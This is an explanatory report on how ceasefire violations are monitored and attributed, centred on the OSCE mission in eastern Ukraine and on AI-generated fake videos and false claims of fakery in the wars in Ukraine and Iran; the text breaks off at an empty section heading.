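# Synthetic Media and Disputed Evidence in Attributing Ceasefire Violations

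## How is a ceasefire monitored, and what does attributing a violation require?

A ceasefire is an arrangement in which one or more parties to an armed conflict commit to stop fighting, temporarily or permanently. *Understanding Ceasefires* (Bara, Clayton and Rustad, 2021) counts more than 2,000 of them between 1989 and 2020. Fighting does not always stop when a ceasefire begins. A ceasefire violation is an act that the agreement forbids, such as firing, advancing, or keeping heavy weapons in a closed zone. When one side alleges a violation, somebody has to establish what happened and attribute it, which means finding which party, and where possible which unit, committed it.

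The evidence for attributing a violation may be a patrol's notes, the word of the parties' own officers, a satellite image or a villager's phone video. Generative AI, software that produces realistic pictures, video and sound on request, weakens recorded evidence because anyone can now fabricate a recording cheaply, and anyone incriminated by an authentic one can call it fake. Most documented fakes come from open warfare and few from monitored ceasefires, but practical knowledge of attribution comes largely from monitored ceasefires, including those in Sudan's Nuba Mountains, Colombia and eastern Ukraine.

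### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means observing, on site or remotely, how the parties behave under an agreement. Verification means assessing whether a party has complied with a specific provision, and includes following up on incidents. Practitioners distinguish the two differently. The United Nations' *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022) says the terms have no set definitions and advises the parties to agree on what each one commits them to.

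*Ceasefire Verification and Monitoring*, a training text from the Public International Law and Policy Group (PILPG), which advises parties to peace negotiations, describes verification as the work of a small, usually military team of specialists who check, for instance, whether a party has moved its heavy weapons as promised. Monitoring takes many more people because they must be present where incidents may occur. Buchanan, Clayton and Ramsbotham note in *Ceasefire monitoring* (2021) that either activity can exist without the other, as in the Philippines, which had only monitoring, and Northern Ireland, which had only verification.

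The United Nations distinguishes passive monitoring, in which a mission gathers reports but can do little to check them, from active monitoring, in which it has the staff and access to verify them. Preliminary ceasefires, which pause the fighting so that talks can start, often allow only passive monitoring.

When an agreement provides for the whole procedure, it runs roughly as follows. Monitors report an incident. A verification team establishes whether it took place and whether it breached a provision. If it did, and if the agreement calls for an inquiry, investigators try to find out who was responsible. An oversight body, usually a political one, then reviews their findings and attributes culpability. Formal attribution is therefore a committee's decision, for which the technical findings serve only as evidence.

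### Who does the monitoring

Bara and colleagues estimate that about 70 per cent of ceasefires have no monitoring or verification provisions. For the rest, negotiators choose among a few kinds of monitoring body. The template agreement in PILPG's *Ceasefire Drafter's Handbook* sets out an international commission, a joint commission and an internal one.

A monitoring mission is a third-party body that observes and reports on a ceasefire with the parties' agreement. The United Nations has had a military observer group between India and Pakistan since 1949. Regional organisations such as the African Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) are now as likely as the United Nations to oversee a ceasefire. Outsiders bring training and some claim to impartiality, but they depend on the parties for access, and their governments tend to withdraw them when the fighting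 gets worse, which is when their reports would matter most. Their impartiality is easy to compromise. Norway both mediated and monitored the 2002 ceasefire in Sri Lanka, and Buchanan and colleagues cite it as the standard example of a conflict of interest, because a mediator who reports a violation puts the talks at risk.

In a joint commission, officers from the opposing sides meet, often with a third party, to handle incidents. The field version is nicknamed "three in a jeep" because one representative of each side and one outsider go out in the same vehicle. The method worked well in the Nuba Mountains after 2002. Colombia adopted it in 2016 for the ceasefire between the government and the FARC guerrillas. The United Nations coordinated, and the two Colombian parties decided by consensus. Officers who have looked at the same crater together are less likely to dismiss each other's account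 of it. However, each side judges its own conduct, and the method is poorly suited to conflicts among five or ten armed groups.

The parties can also monitor a ceasefire themselves, with or without civilians. Myanmar's 2015 ceasefire agreement set up a monitoring committee of the army, ethnic armed organisations and civil society, with no international member. Local civilians know the area and the fighters and can reach an incident quickly. But they risk reprisals, and armed groups often dismiss their reports as biased.

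### Reasons for attribution, and doubts about it

Clayton and Sticher (2021), in *The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War*, give two reasons to identify who broke a ceasefire. A public finding makes a breach more politically damaging because allies, donors and voters can hold the violator responsible. Knowing the circumstances also makes it possible to tell accidents from deliberate attacks, which lowers the risk that the two sides return to war over a mistake.

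The argument that violations have consequences depends on someone being able to impose them. In *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, Verjee and Sticher (2025) argue that the OSCE mission in eastern Ukraine weakened its monitoring by recording violations without naming the side responsible. *Ceasefire monitoring under fire*, a study of the same mission, also lists the inability to attribute violations among the mission's limits. Without attribution, each side's supporters could condemn the other side and do nothing more.

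Accidental violations can endanger a ceasefire because of how armies react. A commander who believes the enemy attacked on purpose will want to retaliate. Too weak a response invites more attacks, while one that is too strong or aimed at the wrong people may end the ceasefire. Bara and colleagues report that Claudia Wiehler's study of two ceasefires in Mindanao, in the southern Philippines, showed that mistaken or disproportionate retaliation can escalate violence. Sticher (2021), in *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts*, observes that ceasefires also give openings to spoilers, armed groups or factions that want the ceasefire to fail, even when the leaders on both sides are committed to a settlement. The parties may then misread the resulting violations.

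Monitored ceasefires last longer than unmonitored ones, in wars between states and within them, and Clayton and Sticher associate compliance mechanisms in civil-war ceasefires with longer pauses in violence. Some of this must be selection, because parties that let monitors in are more likely to have meant to stop fighting anyway. These correlations also don't separate the effect of naming violators from the effects of everything else monitors do.

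Some practitioners prefer not to name violators. Several participants in the workshops behind Buchanan and colleagues' study argued that monitoring should build confidence between the parties rather than punish them, because an accused party turns defensive and may abandon its commitments. Monitors' safety also often depends on seeming neutral. For Yemen, the office of the United Nations envoy was designing a mechanism to help the parties resolve incidents without tabulating each violation, partly because its monitors could not have reached most of the sites. An essay from the Oslo Forum (2019), a gathering of conflict mediators, questions the assumptions that monitors can report accurately and in time, that their information deters violations, and that a bad reputation harms a party more than continued fighting benefits it. Any of these may be false in a fragmented conflict. Buchanan and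 colleagues report that in South Sudan even serious violations brought no meaningful consequences and monitoring appears to have changed little.

These doubts apply mainly to public blame. Two commanders can learn privately, through a joint commission, that a shell was fired by mistake, but a violation can hurt a side politically only if others learn of it. Both require someone to establish the facts first.

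### Five questions and one shell

An attribution has to answer five questions, in this order:

1. Is the record authentic?
2. Where and when did someone make it?
3. What does it show?
4. Who did it?
5. Did the agreement forbid it?

An invented incident shows how each of them can be disputed. Two armies, a northern and a southern, have signed a ceasefire that took effect at midnight on 1 March. A buffer zone lies between them, and neither may fire weapons or keep mortars or artillery there. On the evening of 9 March a shell lands in a field outside a village in the zone and kills two cows. A farmer films the explosion on a phone. The clip is on social media within the hour, and the northern command accuses the south.

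The southern spokesman replies that the video is AI-generated. If that is true, the north has fabricated an attack or fallen for someone else's fabrication; otherwise, the south is trying to cover up a real attack. Determining whether the video is authentic would not settle whether the south attacked. Even if the video is fake, a shell may have landed that nobody filmed, and an authentic video would show only that a camera recorded an explosion somewhere.

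Suppose the south drops that claim and says instead that the footage is genuine but dates from February, before the ceasefire, or comes from another valley. Old footage with a new caption can deceive as well as AI-generated footage can. Small errors in location matter too. A field three hundred metres outside the buffer zone falls under different rules, and the two armies may hold different maps of the zone.

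Even when the place and time of a clip are settled, the two sides can disagree about what it shows. An explosion in a field may be an incoming shell, an old landmine set off by a cow, or engineers destroying ammunition left over from the war. Monitors who reach the crater and find the tail fins of a mortar bomb can rule out the landmine. Such disputes also arise without video. In January 1999, while the OSCE was monitoring a ceasefire in Kosovo, a mass shooting took place at Rakovina, and the Yugoslav government said the victims had died in a traffic accident.

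Monitors must then establish who fired. Both armies have the same mortars, perhaps because they were once one army. The shape of the crater suggests that the bomb came from the south-east, where the southern army has a battery, but a militia that never signed the ceasefire also operates in the woods there. The south suggests that the north shelled its own side of the valley to win sympathy. If a southern crew did fire, monitors still have to find out whether it was ordered to or misread the range. A video of a shell landing seldom helps with any of this, because the people who fired it were several kilometres away, off camera.

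Suppose the south admits that it fired the shell. Its commander may say that the crew was firing at a northern drone team that had entered the zone, and that the agreement allows self-defence. Or the commander may say that the shell was a stray from a training exercise behind the southern line, and that the text prohibits only "offensive action". No forensic method can settle this argument, because it depends on the wording of the agreement and on what happened before the shell was fired. Negotiators who foresee such arguments spend a lot of time on definitions. In Colombia, the commission that drafted the ceasefire needed about three months just to define it as an end to offensive actions between the state's forces and the FARC.

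The questions are in logical order, but an investigator may well answer them in a different one. If the agreement plainly permits the act, there is no need to date the video. But finding that a named party committed a violation requires answers to all five questions, and a confident answer to one does not make the next easier.

### Where synthetic media enter

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that AI has generated or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic media made to pass as a real recording of a person or event. The liar's dividend is the advantage someone gains by dismissing authentic evidence as fake, relying on people's awareness that fakes exist. Researchers have tested whether this tactic works.

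Deepfakes and false claims that genuine footage is a deepfake both bear first on authenticity, even when a forger's aim is to mislead investigators on a later question. For example, someone who wants to blame the south might take genuine footage of a mortar team and add southern insignia to its truck. The forgery gives a false answer about who fired, but an investigator who detects the alteration can reject it before reaching that question. PILPG lists deepfakes among the ways technology can undermine the quality of a mission's information, and Buchanan and colleagues warn of new forms of manipulation by the parties.

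Many recorded disputes in monitored ceasefires have been about who was responsible or what the agreement covered, and such disputes can arise without forged video. Buchanan and colleagues write that the first ceasefire framework in eastern Ukraine was closer to a declaration of intent than to a set of rules, so it was often unclear what monitors should check. India's 1997 ceasefire with Naga separatists had so little detail that, according to a study summarised by Bara and colleagues, different parts of the Indian state interpreted it differently and violence continued. In South Sudan, monitors wrote in April 2019 that they had to separate violence belonging to the conflict from violence over cattle and traditional rivalries. A commander could abuse that distinction by presenting an attack as a cattle raid.

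Disputes about ambiguous wording usually go to a higher security or political body, where the procedure can matter as much as the evidence. Most agreements provide for decision by consensus or by majority vote. Under consensus, a party must agree to any finding that it committed a violation. The United Nations notes that a third party may sometimes hold the deciding vote, which makes a finding possible over one side's objection.

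The harm a disputed video does depends largely on whether monitors can reach the site. If a patrol can get there the next morning, it can still examine the crater and fragments and speak to witnesses, even if the video turns out to be worthless. A mission that cannot get there must rely on recordings. *Exploring the Use of Technology for Remote Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification* (Grand-Clément, 2022), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, found that missions have used technology mostly to collect data for monitoring, and that it seems less suited to verification. Yet monitors have to depend on technology when they cannot enter an area, as in Syria in 2016, when monitoring on the ground was too dangerous.

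## How did the OSCE mission in Ukraine record violations, and how far could it attribute them?

The OSCE ran the Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine from March 2014 until shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022. It was the world's largest mission devoted to monitoring a ceasefire, and it used more remote sensing than any earlier one. The parties broke the ceasefire hundreds of times on an ordinary day.

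### A mandate older than the war

The 57 states of the OSCE, including Russia and Ukraine, agreed on the mission by consensus on 21 March 2014, three days after Russia annexed Crimea. They sent unarmed civilians to gather information on security across Ukraine, establish the facts of particular incidents and help people on opposing sides talk. That spring, fighting broke out in the Donbas, Ukraine's industrial east, between the Ukrainian army and Russian-backed forces that had proclaimed "people's republics" in Donetsk and Luhansk. The Minsk agreements of September 2014 and February 2015 then required the mission to monitor a ceasefire and verify the withdrawal of heavy weapons. As Friedrich and Mackiewicz (2025) recount in *Presence without Power*, the states never updated the mandate to include these tasks, largely because they feared they could not agree on a new one.

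The Minsk agreements defined neither a ceasefire violation nor the line of contact between the two sides. Alexander Hug, formerly the mission's principal deputy chief monitor, writes in *Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification and the Use of Technology* (2024) that with few exceptions they used the terms "ban on firing" or "comprehensive ceasefire" without further explanation. A mortar round is clearly a breach even without a definition, but a rule that guns must stay a certain distance behind a line is hard to verify if the parties have not agreed where the line runs.

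By 2019 the mission had some 1,400 staff, including about 800 monitors from more than 40 countries, according to *A Peaceful Presence* (2021), the OSCE's own study of the mission's first five years. The monitors covered a conflict zone almost the size of Switzerland, with a contact line of about 500 kilometres. They did not patrol at night or on unpaved roads, where mines were a danger. In April 2017 a patrol vehicle hit a suspected mine, killing Joseph Stone, an American paramedic. Armed men also turned patrols back at checkpoints. Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka (2020), in *Technological Innovation in the OSCE*, report that 92 per cent of the restrictions on the mission's movement between July and September 2019 occurred in areas outside government control. The monitors also had no regular access to some 400 kilometres of the Russian border that Ukraine no longer controlled. Friedrich and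 Mackiewicz conclude that the mission ended up paying too much attention to the Ukrainian side because it could see that side. The mission responded to the restrictions by listing every refusal of access in its daily reports.

### From a distant explosion to a published line

Monitors on patrol recorded "what they heard and saw". In practice, they counted explosions and bursts of gunfire and noted the time, direction, estimated distance and, if they could tell, the weapon. On 11 August 2016, for instance, a patrol in government-held Avdiivka heard 25 explosions and numerous bursts of small-arms and heavy-machine-gun fire three to five kilometres to the south and south-east. The published entry classed the explosions as "undetermined".

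The OSCE mission often recorded explosions as undetermined. *OSCE records over 660 ceasefire violations in eastern Ukraine on Nov 18* (2021), a summary of one of the mission's daily reports by Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform, lists 150 explosions in the Donetsk region: 29 outgoing, five impacts, one airburst and 115 undetermined. The mission could not establish whether a gun had fired or a shell had landed in more than three-quarters of these cases, so anyone trying to work out who fired would have to start without that information.

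Cameras allowed the mission to record violations at night, when most of the shooting took place. By April 2021, according to The Global Observatory (2021), an online publication on peace operations, the mission had 27 fixed cameras running around the clock at hotspots and crossing points, and its technical systems recorded most violations. According to Friedrich and Mackiewicz, the cameras alone recorded up to a third of violations in 2020 and 2021. The cameras stood on mounts about six metres high and sent their pictures over an encrypted satellite link to a monitoring centre in Kyiv, where operators cut out a clip of each violation, sometimes hundreds in a day.

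Clips like these mostly show something in the air. OstroV's *OSCE SMM records almost 49 thousand facts of violations in Donbas* (2021) reports that the mission recorded 48,749 violations in the year from 27 July 2020. These included 13,975 explosions, 25,005 bursts and 9,316 projectiles in flight, but only 265 muzzle flashes, fewer than one for every 180 violations. Of these four types, only a muzzle flash shows where the weapon stood.

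Drones were better at finding weapons than at observing them in use. Patrols carried small quadcopters with a range of three to five kilometres, and some teams flew fixed-wing models that reached 15 to 30 kilometres. Long-range drones could fly about 160 kilometres and carried infrared cameras, so they could watch rear areas and the border after dark. Giardullo and colleagues report that in the third quarter of 2019, long-range drones found 44 per cent of the weapons that broke the withdrawal rules, patrols found 34 per cent, mini-drones 14 per cent, and aerial or satellite imagery seven per cent. Such weapons are much easier to attribute than gunfire, because a howitzer parked in a village almost certainly belongs to whoever holds the village.

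After shells hit houses or fields, monitors examined the craters to work out the direction of fire. They also used drone pictures to find craters and damage they could not reach on foot. A crater gave them a bearing but not the gun's position. Along much of the contact line only two forces faced each other, so a bearing often pointed to one of them, but monitors could not tell from it which unit had fired or whether anyone had ordered it to.

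The mission produced 50 to 60 patrol reports a day, in addition to imagery. A reporting unit in Kyiv merged the patrol reports into one text, the OSCE's conflict prevention centre in Vienna checked it, and the country holding the OSCE's yearly chairmanship had to clear it before publication. From April 2014 the mission published a report every day, which no other OSCE field operation had done. Weekly reports, with maps of drone flights and details of jamming, went only to the member states. The Chief Monitor decided which footage to make public, and released little of it.

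The yearly totals to 2019 come from an OSCE study. The final row is OstroV's figure for the year after the parties agreed on additional measures to strengthen the ceasefire.

| Period | Violations the mission recorded |
|---|---|
| 2015 (incomplete) | 78,211 |
| 2016 | 316,397 |
| 2017 | 401,336 |
| 2018 | 312,544 |
| 2019 | 299,633 |
| 27 July 2020 to early August 2021 | 48,749 |

The OSCE calls these figures indicative. A burst of rifle fire and a heavy shell each add one to the total, and a new camera at a busy spot raises the count even if firing has not increased. The figures still show trends and hotspots reasonably well. Verjee and Sticher object that technology makes it tempting for a mission to track every shot, though a mission learns little from this about how much any violation matters.

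### Facts without names

The mandate told the mission to "establish and report facts". The OSCE read this phrase narrowly, although who fired a shell is arguably a fact too. In its view, impartiality required the mission to report every relevant detail it could establish, but barred it from acting as an arbiter or assigning responsibility. Hug, who had by then left the mission, told an interviewer in March 2019 that it was not up to the media or the mission to decide questions of guilt. Giardullo and colleagues note that the rule applied even when the monitors had identified the violator.

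When a report placed a patrol in a certain town and outgoing fire two kilometres to its east, readers with a map of the front line could often guess which side had fired. In August 2018 the mission released drone footage of trucks crossing by night between Russia and the area outside government control, on a dirt road with no border post. One of the trucks seen on this route carried an armoured personnel carrier. Russia denied taking part in the war, and the mission did not say whose trucks they were. Two months later the magazine *Foreign Policy* quoted Hug as saying that the OSCE had seen no direct evidence of Russian involvement, then removed the remark with a note that it "did not convey his intended view".

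The mission was more willing to assign blame for attacks on its own equipment. In October 2017 its Twitter account reported that the "LPR", the self-proclaimed Luhansk republic, was using a laser to blind one of its cameras. But the OSCE lacked the expertise to investigate Stone's death, so it asked the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission in Switzerland to do so. The commission concluded that nobody had targeted the patrol, and its terms also prevented it from assigning criminal responsibility.

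There were practical reasons for this restraint. Russia was one of the states that had to consent to any wider mandate. The monitors also depended on both armies for access, which they used to arrange local truces so that engineers could repair water and power lines. They arranged more than 2,700 of these between 2017 and 2019, or two to three a day on average. Commanders seem unlikely to have agreed so often if the monitors had been publicly accusing them of violations, although nobody tested this. *Localized Ceasefires* (2025), a study of these truces, treats them as one of the mission's useful innovations but notes the mission's limited ability to assign responsibility.

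Some member states objected that the mission was too vague about who was shooting. *Ceasefire monitoring under fire* lists the lack of attribution among the mission's weaknesses, while acknowledging that attribution would have made the mission's work harder. Friedrich and Mackiewicz think that a finding against Russia could have forced some accountability on it, but they note that the Minsk agreements contained no sanctions, so a named violator would have faced little more than embarrassment.

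The mission passed incidents to the Joint Centre for Control and Coordination, a commission of Ukrainian and Russian officers that was supposed to follow up violations. The Russian officers withdrew in 2017. The OSCE found that even before the withdrawal, the signatories rarely acted on violations, including when responsibility was clear.

### How the parties used the reports

Because the mission would not name violators, others used its reports to do so. The OSCE records intense debates in Vienna in which states cited the reports to blame each other. Ukrinform's *'DPR' militants fire on OSCE drone* named a perpetrator with only a small change to the mission's account. The mission had written that someone fired on its drone in Pikuzy, a village controlled by the Donetsk republic, and called this "another effort to prevent SMM from monitoring". Ukrinform inferred from the location who had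 fired, probably correctly, but the mission had not drawn that conclusion.

Russia tended to cite single incidents. Officials who took part in the talks told Friedrich and Mackiewicz that Russian negotiators repeatedly raised particular violations, even in phone calls between heads of state, to support their claim that Ukraine was breaking the agreement. The totals gave more support to Kyiv's case. In the third quarter of 2019, 80 per cent of the weapons found in breach of the withdrawal lines were in areas outside government control, even though the monitors had poorer access there.

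Spoken remarks could spread in the same way. In January 2017 Hug said in Donetsk that Ukrainian forces were setting up new positions near a water filter station, and Russian media quoted him. After fighting flared nearby, the news site *Ukrainska Pravda* suggested that Hug had given away the positions and perhaps provoked the attack. Härtel, Pisarenko and Umland (2021), in *The OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine*, do not decide whether the charge was fair, but they think such allegations damaged the mission's image and the OSCE's standing as a mediator. The mission also helped arrange the truce that let technicians repair the station.

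### Shooting at the witnesses

Both sides fired at the drones and jammed their signals. Giardullo and colleagues cite a figure of almost two attacks a week. The OSCE counts 29 drones lost between October 2014 and March 2019, about two-thirds of them over areas outside government control and nearly a third over Ukrainian-held territory. The exact shares do not fit a total of 29, because they put 2 per cent of the losses over the contact line and a single drone would be more than 3 per cent. The losses of the first five years included nine long-range drones. The supplier of the first model gave up its contract because of the risk, and the mission flew no long-range drones for more than 18 months, until March 2018.

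The circumstances of the mission's drone losses do not all implicate the same side. On 27 October 2018 the mission lost a long-range drone while it was following a truck convoy in the occupied area, as the Kyiv Post reported in *OSCE loses drone monitoring trucks in Russian-occupied east of Ukraine*. In July 2016 a long-range drone lost contact and crashed after flying over government-held Avdiivka, according to an OSCE spot report. On one day in August 2019, the OSCE (2019) reported small-arms fire at its mini-drones near two government-held villages and near one village on the other side, where it lost the drone.

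Soldiers also destroyed some of the mission's cameras and dazzled others with spotlights and lasers. In Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE mission concerned about attacks on its drones in Donbas*, Hug calls the shooting down of drones a direct attack on the mission's mandate. Jamming was harder to attribute than gunfire because it leaves no crater, and the mission sometimes could not be sure it had happened. The OSCE's daily report of 11 November 2021 separates "jamming" from "probable jamming" and lists a mini-drone that its operators lost control of near Perevalsk.

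### Did the sensors cause violations?

Aly Verjee, who advised the mediators in South Sudan and later wrote *Ceasefire monitoring under fire*, has argued that monitoring can provoke the parties to a ceasefire as well as restrain them. *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring* (Verjee, 2025) shows this with more than 100 interviews from Kosovo, South Sudan, Sri Lanka and Ukraine. For remote sensing in Ukraine, Verjee used 52 interviews and written exchanges with former monitors to identify four mechanisms behind these effects.

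- Remote sensing creates a new and cheaper kind of violation. Shooting at a drone kills no one, so it costs less politically than shooting at a patrol.
- The parties want to know how much the monitors can see, and so they have a reason to test it.
- Camera evidence can devalue older methods. Once a recording becomes the standard of proof, a party can shrug off what a patrol heard or a villager described.
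- The equipment may improve the parties' military skills without anyone intending it.

Other accounts fit the last of these. Giardullo and colleagues describe the Donbas as a training ground for Russian electronic warfare, and a Ukrainian officer told Dorn there was concern that the parties were secretly watching the mission's video feeds. The parties may have used the mission's cameras for reconnaissance, though this concern does not prove that anyone watched the feeds.

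There is also a case that monitoring deterred violations, though the evidence is limited. Giardullo and colleagues assert that monitoring, by people or machines, had a deterrent effect and helped prevent outright attacks, but they support this with a statement by the mission's own chief monitor. Kemp (2026), in *Enabling Peace*, a paper on technology for a future ceasefire, argues that soldiers would hardly have bothered to attack the cameras if being filmed meant nothing to them. This is persuasive up to a point. The attacks show that some commanders disliked the cameras, but they responded by removing them, and the shooting continued.

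Attacks on the mission's equipment cannot explain much of the violence. Two attacks a week make about a hundred a year, and even if each involved dozens of shots, they would come to about 1 per cent of the 316,397 violations recorded in 2016. Deterrence by the equipment does not explain the yearly totals well either. Recorded violations fell to about a sixth of the 2019 level after the parties agreed on the additional measures of July 2020, but the mission's equipment had barely changed. It had 24 fixed cameras and some 50 smaller drones at the time of Giardullo and colleagues' article, and 27 cameras and about 50 drones in April 2021. A change in orders probably explains the fall.

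Verjee's interviews are also limited because they were with monitors, not soldiers. Monitors can describe what soldiers did to a drone but can only infer why. The study makes a good case that the four mechanisms operated, but neither it nor any other study measures whether the ceasefire would have been quieter without the sensors. *Do Eyes in the Sky Ensure Peace on the Ground?* (Sticher and Verjee, 2023) found that little is known about when such technology helps compliance and that scholars disagree about its effects.

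### Trust in machines and trust in monitors

Hug examines whether information from technology is more legitimate and trustworthy than information from people. One advantage of technology on Hug's list, as Kemp summarises it, is that it can blunt allegations of bias or inaccuracy against human monitors. In Ukraine, both sides distrusted the mission's staff. Of its 766 monitoring officers in December 2019, 41 were Russian, and Ukrainians suspected many of them of spying. Moscow accused local Ukrainian staff of passing information to the Ukrainian army. The argument for technology has a gap, however, since somebody owns and operates the equipment. The mission's satellite images came from the United States and the European Union, and a private contractor's crews flew the long-range drones.

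Hug nonetheless wanted technology used only alongside patrols, and held that more information does not improve compliance unless the parties have agreed how to attribute violations and follow them up. Kemp, citing Verjee, warns against ranking machine records above the monitors' own, because a party could then disown any violation that no device had captured. Both are judgements by experienced people, and nobody seems to have measured whether commanders or the public in the Donbas believed a clip more readily than a patrol report.

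There is little sign that the parties disputed whether the mission's imagery was authentic. The quarrels that Härtel and colleagues describe concern Russian influence over the OSCE, the wording of statements, the missing night patrols, and what Hug said and to whom. The closest thing they cite to a charge of falsification is a January 2020 headline from InformNapalm, a Ukrainian volunteer investigation group, that alleged "manipulations" in the mission's reports. The headline also mentioned the growing number of Russian observers, so the suspicion fell on the observers rather than the imagery. Giardullo and colleagues list preventing data tampering among the difficulties of running cameras, but as a technical task, alongside obtaining security guarantees. Neither they nor Friedrich and Mackiewicz mention a party calling a clip fabricated.

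Not much can be concluded from that silence. The mission published little footage, and its reports accused nobody by name, so there was little to call fake and no need to do so. The mission also closed in 2022, before press officers could easily make convincing AI-generated video.

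## What fakes, and what false accusations of fakery, have recent wars produced?

Realistic AI video with matching sound came into general use only in the months before Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Wars since then, especially in Iran and Ukraine, have produced many fakes and many false accusations of fakery, nearly all during open warfare.

The cases differ in whether the event took place and in whether the recording is authentic. People fabricate recordings of events that happened as well as events that didn't. They also dismiss authentic recordings as synthetic or post them with false captions. Satellite images can fall into any of these groups, but they pose a separate problem because few viewers know what a real one should look like.

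### Captures that never took place

On 15 June 2026 footage appeared of soldiers holding Russian flags in the west and south-west of Kostyantynivka, a fortified city in Ukraine's Donetsk region, and in the nearby village of Dovha Balka. Russia's defence ministry announced the capture of Dovha Balka the same day. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that maps the front, immediately questioned the footage, suggesting in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 15, 2026* (2026) that the videos "may be AI-generated", which would fit earlier Russian operations.

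Other evidence also counted against the claims. A Ukrainian corps commander, hardly a neutral witness, put the number of Russian soldiers inside the city at 93 to 153. The commander also said that a Russian brigade had recently published a high-quality video of soldiers with flags, and that Ukrainian forces struck those soldiers soon afterwards, so some of the flag-raisers were probably real. Ukraine's military describes Russian infantry who slip into the edge of a village in pairs and film themselves with a flag without holding any ground. An authentic clip like this can support a false claim of control, just as a synthetic one can.

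A fake from Bilyi Kolodiaz, a settlement in the Kharkiv region, is better documented. In July 2026 a Telegram channel with more than 75,000 subscribers announced the settlement's capture and posted drone footage of a soldier with a Russian flag. The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains* describes how the open-source project GeoConfirmed exposed it. Someone had added the soldier to genuine drone footage. The analysts located the footage in the right place, so geolocation alone would not have revealed the edit. At one point the soldier vanishes for no visible reason, and then the flag does. Another researcher compared the clip with a satellite image and found that the soldier would have been three metres wide.

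GeoConfirmed called the Bilyi Kolodiaz video the first case of AI simulating a Russian capture, although ISW had voiced suspicions weeks earlier. Kyiv Post had also reported in May that Ukraine's counter-disinformation centre rejected a surrender video from Piskunivka as AI-generated. Despite the exposure of the Bilyi Kolodiaz video, Russia's defence ministry announced the village's "liberation" a week after it appeared, while the Ukrainian General Staff placed Russian forces 10 kilometres away.

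By November, ISW had identified 35 videos that Russian units and pro-war bloggers had probably generated or altered with AI, according to NV's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), which summarises *Financial Times* reporting. In one, which the defence ministry circulated, a soldier waves a flag from a ruined building in Dobropillya. Ruslan Leviev of the Conflict Intelligence Team, an open-source investigation group, noticed that the flag suddenly hangs from the pole by a different edge, which video compression cannot explain. Ukrainian forces still held their lines in the city nearly three weeks after President Putin announced its fall.

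*Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026), an ISW special report from September, treats the videos as part of a wider Russian campaign. Daniel Mealie, who leads ISW's geospatial team, thinks individual combat units make them on their own initiative, without central direction. The units seem to be responding to pressure from above. In July a pro-war Russian channel described a commander who had hidden the loss of ground by sending flag videos up the chain of command, until one showed a soldier whose legs did not touch the ground. The army's own generals may therefore be the first people deceived. A joint commission depends on what each side's officers submit, and a general could pass on a subordinate's forgery in good faith.

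The incentives would change under a ceasefire, though. An army at war gains from appearing to advance, but if the agreement forbids advancing, the same video would be evidence of a violation. A forger would have more reason to show the other side moving forward, or to backdate a capture to the day before the ceasefire and so shift the line on the map. The incentives would also change for faked strikes. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) reports that a Russian blogger claimed an artillery strike in Druzhkivka on 15 November 2026, using a clip that ISW cited as AI-doctored. The clip credited a Russian army corps with the strike, which would have implicated the corps in a violation if the strike had been in a closed zone.

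Some fakes show invented events to affect morale, without making a claim about a particular place. The AFP report *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war*, published by Prothom Alo, describes dozens of AI-generated videos of Ukrainian soldiers surrendering or weeping while the battle for Pokrovsk was still going on. The German broadcaster DW found one such video, of a tearful conscript, in a dozen languages, and a single post of it had at least 1.8 million views.

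### Synthetic pictures of real attacks

On 23 June 2025 Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many of its dissidents. Within an hour, a clip of a neat explosion blowing the gates apart was on social media. Israel's foreign minister posted it, and Sky News and the BBC shared it, according to *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025). Alimardani and Gregory work for WITNESS, a human rights organisation that runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a group of specialists who examine suspicious recordings. Forensic analysis, which the group corroborated, pointed to AI. The clip contained still images of the gates from an article published in 2021, which someone could have animated.

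The attack was real but far from neat. It killed residents and passers-by, and visiting relatives and prisoners were also among the casualties. Anyone relying on the clip would have correctly identified the target and the attacker but misjudged the effects. That is a serious error in a ceasefire inquiry, where the whole argument may be about whether an act of self-defence was proportionate.

Specialists disagreed about whether another video from the same war was fake. Iranian state media circulated it on 15 June 2025, and it appeared to show an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in northern Tehran. Some of the Rapid Response Force's tools found traces of generative AI, and its experts pointed to physical inconsistencies. BBC Verify and the digital forensics specialist Hany Farid found no conclusive signs of fakery. The file was hard to test because it was a recording of a CCTV screen and had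 no metadata. Others had independently confirmed the strike and its casualties, so the attack itself was not in doubt.

People also make synthetic images of real attacks out of sympathy, or for effect. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed around 170 people, according to Iranian authorities. The British MP Zarah Sultana shared an image of the burials. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, investigated the image, a forensic expert judged it to be AI-generated. The account behind the earliest copy said it had shared the picture as a symbol. Iran's embassy in Austria posted an image of a blood-spattered schoolbag. *AI on the frontlines*, a survey of fact-checks by members of the European Broadcasting Union, reports that Google's detector identified the image as made with Google's AI.

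Such pictures can make authentic evidence easier to dismiss. In April 2026 Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel commentator, posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as evidence of the killing of protesters that January. BBC Verify and Full Fact exposed it. The killings were real, but Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, argue that the fake supported the Iranian government's claim that all documentation of them was suspect. This is plausible, though they do not show that the image changed anyone's mind.

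Manipulated images can also come through established channels. DW traced AI-manipulated photographs that had reached *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster RTL to an Iranian agency, SalamPix. SalamPix had supplied them to the French agency Abaca Press, and other agencies passed them on to newsrooms, with each buyer relying on its supplier.

### Authentic recordings dismissed as fake

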